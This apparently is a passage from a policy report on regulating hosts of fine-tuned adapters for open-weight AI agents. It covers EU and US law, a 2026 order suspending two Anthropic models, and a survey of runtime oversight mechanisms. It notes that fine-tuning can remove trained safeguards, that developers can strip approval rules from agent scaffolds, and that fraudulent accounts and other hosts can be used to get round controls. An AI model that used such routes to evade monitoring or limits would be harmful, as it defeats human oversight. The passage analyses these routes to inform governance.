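Yet people can evidently find hosts for image models too, even though many could run them at home. Wang and colleagues looked for the models in their study at two companies that sell image generation through an API. One, Runware, offered 3,928, most of which came from Civitai or the archive. Neither company publishes usage figures, so nobody outside knows how many customers ran them.

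## What do laws and policy proposals ask of these providers?

Payment companies did more than legislators to change what Civitai hosted. A company that runs agentic adapters would also have few legal duties specific to it. Most AI laws place duties on whoever trained a large model, but a host didn't train the base model and often didn't train the adapter.

### Provider, deployer or neither

The EU's AI Act divides responsibility mainly between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI model or system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. An inference provider isn't automatically a "provider" under the Act.

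In the mailbox case, the company that trained the base model is the model's provider. The developer is the provider of an AI system if she sells her agent under her own name, and its deployer if she uses it in her business. Weights & Biases attaches her adapter to a base model and returns text. It didn't develop the model or the agent and doesn't use the agent for its own purposes, so for her traffic it is probably neither a provider nor a deployer.

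A host that does more than run adapters could acquire a role under the Act. AWS offers customers an agent feature along with the model, which brings it closer to supplying a system. The Act also requires the provider of a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, to agree in writing with the suppliers of its components and services on the information and technical access the provider needs. Once those rules apply, a host might have to explain its service to a customer who provides such a system, but it still wouldn't have to examine the customer's adapter.

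*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of ways to govern models while they are running, cites an analysis by Kontosis that found the same gap. The Act places duties on the developers of general-purpose models but leaves largely unresolved who is responsible for harm once somebody else deploys them.

### One third of the original compute

A developer who fine-tunes a model by training an adapter might become the provider of a new model. Under guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025, someone who modifies a general-purpose model takes on a model provider's duties if the modification uses more than one third of the computation used to train the original. Those duties, such as documenting the model and summarising its training data, cover only the modification.

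Adapters don't come close to that limit. A standard estimate of the operations needed to train a model is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of tokens in the training text. For each token, each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes its prediction and four when the training program works out how to correct it.

An 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens therefore took about 7.2 × 10²³ operations, and one third of that is 2.4 × 10²³. Tuning the model on 100 million tokens takes at most 4.8 × 10¹⁸ operations, which is 50,000 times less than that third. A LoRA adapter takes closer to 3.2 × 10¹⁸, because the training program doesn't calculate corrections for the base model's own weights. One data-centre GPU doing 400 trillion useful operations a second could train the adapter in a little over two hours, but would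 need about 19 years to reach the one-third limit.

If a developer doesn't know how much computation the original model took and can't estimate it, the guidelines set the limit for an ordinary general-purpose model at one third of 10²³ operations. The same adapter would still take only about 1/7,000 of that amount.

A small amount of computation can make a large difference to an agent. Pan and colleagues made a 32-billion-parameter model much better at command-line work by training it on 3,221 recorded runs. If each run was 30,000 tokens long, one pass through them would also come to roughly 100 million tokens. The guideline spares small developers a lot of paperwork, which is a reasonable aim, but it can't identify the adapters that change a model's behaviour most.

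Ansari's survey finds the same emphasis on training elsewhere. The EU threshold for models with systemic risk (10²⁵ operations), a revoked US reporting rule (10²⁶) and Britain's voluntary code all leave out computation used to run a model. The survey also cites four ways, listed by Pistillo and Villalobos, to get a very capable model without crossing a training threshold, including fine-tuning a smaller model that someone else has trained.

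### Notices about hosted files

The EU's Digital Services Act fits a host's position better because it covers companies that store information at a customer's request, including cloud services. An uploaded adapter probably counts as such information. If so, the host must give people an easy way to report illegal content, consider each report carefully, and give the uploader reasons if it removes the file. The host can lose its protection from liability if it knows about illegal content and doesn't act promptly.

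However, the Act bars governments from imposing a general duty to monitor what customers store, so they cannot use it to order a host to screen every upload. It also concerns illegal content, and a file that improves a model's tool calls is lawful in itself. Someone would have to link a particular adapter to an illegal activity and report it, which an agent's victim can rarely do.

Fireworks AI might have further duties because of its public catalogue. If a service spreads customers' content to the public, the Act requires more of it, such as having a process for handling complaints. Small companies are exempt from most of these extra duties.

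### American rules aimed at training

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to identify their foreign customers. The companies would have collected names, addresses, sources of payment, contact details and IP addresses. They would also have reported foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The rule had not been finalized a year later, when President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, the basis for the reporting requirement.

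The proposal would probably have covered only some adapter hosts anyway. It applied to services on which customers can run software of their own choosing, which clearly includes rented GPU servers. It probably doesn't include shared pools, because customers supply only the weights and the host chooses all the software.

California's legislature passed a similar rule in SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. When a customer bought enough computing to train a model covered by the bill, the operator of a large computing cluster would have had to ask who the customer was and what they planned to do. Its successor, SB 53, has no such requirement. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its heaviest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish their safety policies and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE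 Act, signed in December 2025, also applies to large developers. Neither law gives a company duties merely because it runs other people's models.

SB 53 counts a model's original training together with any later fine-tuning by a developer when determining whether the model passes 10²⁶ operations. Read literally, this might make anyone who trains a tiny adapter for a very large open-weight model a frontier developer. Legislators probably didn't intend this, but a host that trains adapters on the largest models may want a lawyer's opinion.

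### The order that took two models offline

In June 2026 the US government made a sudden demand that depended on knowing who a model's users were. It barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The directive arrived at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models* reports that the company had less than ninety minutes to comply.

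Anthropic switched both models off for everybody. It explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the order took effect immediately and that the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". The government lifted the controls on 30 June, eighteen days after imposing them, and Anthropic restored general access the next day.

Some organisations got Mythos 5 back sooner. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) describes a letter of 26 June in which the Commerce Secretary accepted that appropriate safeguards were in place. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* reports that the letter let Anthropic serve named organisations, including their foreign employees. In effect, the government accepted checks on organisations instead of checks on each person's nationality.

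The order was an "is informed" letter. Lawfare explains that the Commerce Department can use such a letter to impose a licence requirement on one company immediately, without first publishing a draft rule for comment. The export rules also treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country. The Harvard Law Review notes that it is still unsettled whether a model's reply to a prompt is an export, and the government withdrew the order before anyone resolved that question.

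An adapter host would have found it even harder to comply. According to Ansari, Anthropic's privacy policy already provides for collecting identity documents in some circumstances, but a host that opens accounts with an email address may have no documents to check. A passport check would identify only the person who opened the account. If the mailbox developer sold her agent to a firm with 50 employees, the host would know nothing about them. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advice to clients from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, warns that compliance may extend to internal tools, autonomous agents and any system that passes prompts to a controlled model.

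People also get around identity checks. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026), an essay that argues for policing access to models rather than restricting their weights, cites Anthropic's disclosure that three Chinese laboratories had collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages around 670 exchanges per account, which wouldn't look unusual for a business customer, so the company had to find the pattern across accounts.

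The episode is a poor test of ordinary identity checks, since few companies could establish every user's nationality in ninety minutes. Hosts could comply much more easily with a rule that gave them a year's notice and required them to verify businesses and record who was responsible for each account.

The order also worked only because people couldn't download the two models. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* objects that export controls depend on physical chokepoints, and switching off a server is about the closest equivalent for software. Stout notes, on open-weight models, that US export rules generally don't cover freely published software. A similar order to the host of an open-weight model would stop the hosted service but leave downloaded copies running.

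### Proposals for intermediaries

Researchers had suggested using companies in the middle of the supply chain well before that order. In 2023, Egan and Heim argued that the US government should require companies that sell computing for advanced AI development to identify their customers, much as banks do under anti-money-laundering rules. Heim and colleagues extended the idea in 2024. In Ansari's summary, they gave compute providers four roles: securers, record-keepers, verifiers and enforcers.

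An adapter host could do some version of each job. It could protect customers' files from theft and stop serving an adapter that causes harm, which is close to what hosts already do for commercial reasons. It could also record which fingerprint each account loaded and check a customer's statement about what an adapter is for, but both would require new work.

The proposals were written for training, where a provider has a fairly small number of customers who run long, expensive jobs. Inference involves a huge number of small requests, many of them written by programs, and Ansari observes that nobody has worked out how customer checks would operate there. Adapters partly solve this problem because a customer uploads an adapter once and may then send a million requests through it. A host could do the slow checks at upload and record only the account and fingerprint afterwards. This would not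 work for adapters generated on demand, because each one might serve a single request.

Chan and colleagues consider agents that run without a deployer, which they define as a company that operates a model and serves it to users. For example, someone might download a model and run it on rented GPUs. For large deployments of this kind, Chan and colleagues suggest that the company supplying the hardware could be an important partner in oversight. Companies whose tools and services the agent uses can also still observe it, wherever the model runs.

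Governments could also regulate the people who modify models. According to Ansari, Williams and colleagues would start with voluntary guidance for these downstream developers and duties on the companies upstream, and would turn to direct regulation only later. This seems sensible when the upstream company controls access, as OpenAI does with fine-tuned versions of its own models. It works less well for agentic adapters on open-weight models, because the company that released the weights may never learn that the adapter exists. That company also has little influence over what people add beyond its licence, which is easier to enforce against a business than against an individual.

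### Twenty mechanisms, and what fine-tuning does to them

Ansari's survey gives the most detailed account of what companies that run models could do. It describes twenty mechanisms: six that monitor what a system is doing, seven that help outsiders verify the resulting evidence, and seven that limit what the system can do. It rates each one's readiness on a four-point scale.

| Rating | What it means | Mechanisms |
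|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable (15) | A major company already has the underlying technology in commercial use | Counting tokens; counting reasoning and cached tokens; tracking the region that serves a request; account identity and request tracing; signed tool calls; reports on capability tests; records of retrieved sources; visible reasoning; access control; output filters; geographic limits; rate limits; rules for agents' actions; sandboxed tools; suspension |
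| Near-term (2) | The technology exists but needs two to three years of integration | Classifying work by which parts of a model are active; hardware proof of which software ran |
| Requires research (2) | Important parts are missing, perhaps for five to ten years | Mathematical proof that a given model produced an output; a hardware-backed certificate for each output |
| Speculative (1) | An academic idea that nobody has put into production | Measuring energy use per request for oversight |

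A second person independently rated seven of the mechanisms, agreed exactly on five, and was one step stricter on the other two. The agreement score was 0.74, where 1 is perfect agreement, but a simpler calculation gives 0.53. With only seven mechanisms, changing one rating would move the higher score by about 0.13. The check makes the ratings a bit more credible, but it didn't cover the rest of the analysis.

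A mechanism counts as "currently deployable" if somebody sells the underlying technology, even if the mechanism would not stop a determined opponent. Ansari judged 13 of the 20 mechanisms adequate against an ordinary user with few resources, 3 against a user with the resources of a state, and none against a state that runs models on its own machines.

The findings on fine-tuning matter most for adapters. Qi and colleagues had already shown that fine-tuning can remove the safeguards a developer trained into a model. Ansari therefore concludes that controls inside the weights are vulnerable to anyone who can change them. A separate output filter, an account's rate limit or the power to suspend a customer can survive fine-tuning, because a fine-tuner can't alter them without also controlling the platform.

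Permission rules and sandboxed tools don't rely on the weights, so they can also work after fine-tuning, provided the fine-tuner doesn't control the scaffold that applies them. But most customers who upload adapters also write their own scaffold. The mailbox developer could remove the rule that requires approval before a deletion, and her host wouldn't know. So for most uploaded adapters, the dependable controls are the ones on the host's own machines.

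In the survey, tests of what a model can do get the best ratings against fine-tuners, because they can reveal that a modified model differs from the original. Ansari flags these ratings for reconsideration because companies report the test results themselves, and a skilled opponent might test one model and deploy another. An adapter host could avoid part of this problem by running the tests itself on the exact file it will serve.

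All the evidence about readiness comes from the documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and AWS, as it stood in May 2026. Ansari searched it for keywords and didn't read every document in full. The sample leaves out specialist adapter hosts, so the count of fifteen doesn't apply to them. Fireworks AI counts tokens, controls access and can close accounts. But it deletes prompts by default, which limits what anyone could trace, and it documents no test of an uploaded adapter's behaviour. The survey lists Together AI among decentralised networks, which is odd because the company rents dedicated GPUs to customers.

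The survey lists ten of the twenty mechanisms as primary tools for platforms that host models, compared with seven for a national regulator, five for an international agreement and one for voluntary self-regulation. A platform can add its own rules to a model developer's. Google, for example, checks images sent to Anthropic's models on its cloud for suspected child abuse, separately from Anthropic's filters. An adapter host could similarly add checks to an open-weight model whose developer runs none.

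### Other places to intervene

Apart from adapter hosts, the obvious places to control agentic add-ons are libraries that distribute adapters, clouds that rent out GPUs, and the tools and services that agents use. Each can be judged by what its operators can see, what they can refuse, and how easily people can get around their controls.

| Control point | What it sees | What it can refuse | How people get round it |
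|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter host | The file, the account and the requests | One adapter or a whole account | Use another host or their own machine |
| Adapter library | The file, its description and who uploaded it, but not its use | To distribute the file | Rename it, share it directly, or never publish it |
| GPU cloud | The customer, payments and how hard the machine is working | To rent the machine | Use another cloud or their own hardware |
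| Tool or service | What the agent does there, but not its adapter or instructions | The action itself | Use stolen credentials or attack a weaker service |

Libraries are the best place to stop a harmful adapter from spreading to strangers, but they have no control over one that its maker never publishes. A business that trains an agentic adapter on its own records has little reason to publish it.

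A GPU cloud usually can't tell one adapter from another, so it has to decide which customers to serve. Someone whom every host has refused would turn to a GPU cloud next if their base model won't fit on a home computer. GPU clouds can therefore play a useful supporting role in controlling adapters for very large models.

Controls at tools and services are the hardest to bypass. The mailbox agent has to reach the mailbox whatever hardware or adapter it uses, so the mail company can always block a mass deletion or ask the owner to confirm it. This also protects the owner against a stronger model with no adapter. But the mail company can't discover that one adapter has started deleting messages for 40 unrelated customers, which a host could find in its own records.

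These companies could help one another. For example, the mail company might report a suspicious deletion to the host, with the time and the tools involved, so the host could look for the adapter responsible. No law described here requires them to share such reports.

### Displacement, cost and power

The first worry about giving hosts legal duties is that harmful users would leave. Ansari cites Alexander, who argues that capable open-weight models have made control through large cloud companies partly obsolete, and Gomes, who warns that restricting access without governing hardware only moves the risk elsewhere. An American law also wouldn't bind a foreign host that sells nothing in the United States, and a customer can reach that host as easily as a domestic one.

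Money-laundering rules have the same difficulty, and governments responded by coordinating. Ansari points out that those rules took more than thirty years to develop and now operate in over 200 jurisdictions, with shared standards and a network through which national agencies exchange information. Hosts could start much smaller, for example with a shared list of fingerprints for adapters that several of them have refused. That would at least prevent a refused customer from uploading the identical file to a competitor. Rules can also start with the largest base models, whose users have the fewest other hosts to choose from.

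Cost is a more immediate problem for small hosts. If a shared-pool host has 1,000 customers like the mailbox developer, each paying about $13 a month, it takes in roughly $156,000 a year. One compliance officer could use up most of that. Large companies can spread the same salary over far more customers, so a strict rule might drive out the small hosts and leave the market to a few big ones. Stout makes a related objection to bans on open-weight models. He thinks the bans would give a small group of American companies legal protection from competition.

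Legislators often exempt small companies from such duties, as the Digital Services Act and SB 53 do in different ways. Under a blanket exemption for small adapter hosts, harmful users would know which companies to use. Scaling the duties to what a company hosts would probably work better. Every host could keep fingerprints and a record of which account loaded each file, because this costs very little. Behavioural tests cost more, and a rule could require them only for adapters on very capable base models. A company that can afford eight data-centre GPUs to run such a model can more plausibly afford a $32 test.

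The objection about power is harder to answer. If a handful of hosts must identify customers and refuse adapters, a government can cut someone off by writing to those companies, and the companies can also do it on their own. The June order, a single letter sent without public notice, quickly led to the loss of two models worldwide. Anthropic said it supported government power to block unsafe deployments, but only through a transparent statutory process based on technical facts, and it argued that this order didn't meet that standard.

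The usual reply is that these companies already have this power. According to the recorded summary of its terms, Fireworks AI can close an account without notice or cause, and a customer has no obvious way to appeal. A law could limit this power by requiring written reasons, a deadline for review and an appeal to someone outside the company. It could also require the government to name a particular adapter or account and show evidence. Ansari also draws on aviation, where separate bodies operate aircraft, write the rules and investigate accidents. With a similar separation, a host would not be the only judge of whether it had wrongly refused an adapter.

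These protections depend on the government following them. The Commerce Department used its existing power to skip public comment, and a new law on adapters wouldn't necessarily remove that power. The law might make a sudden order easier to carry out, because hosts would already have collected customers' names and built a way to refuse them service. That is a good reason to keep identity records separate from records of what customers do, and to limit by statute who can ask for both.
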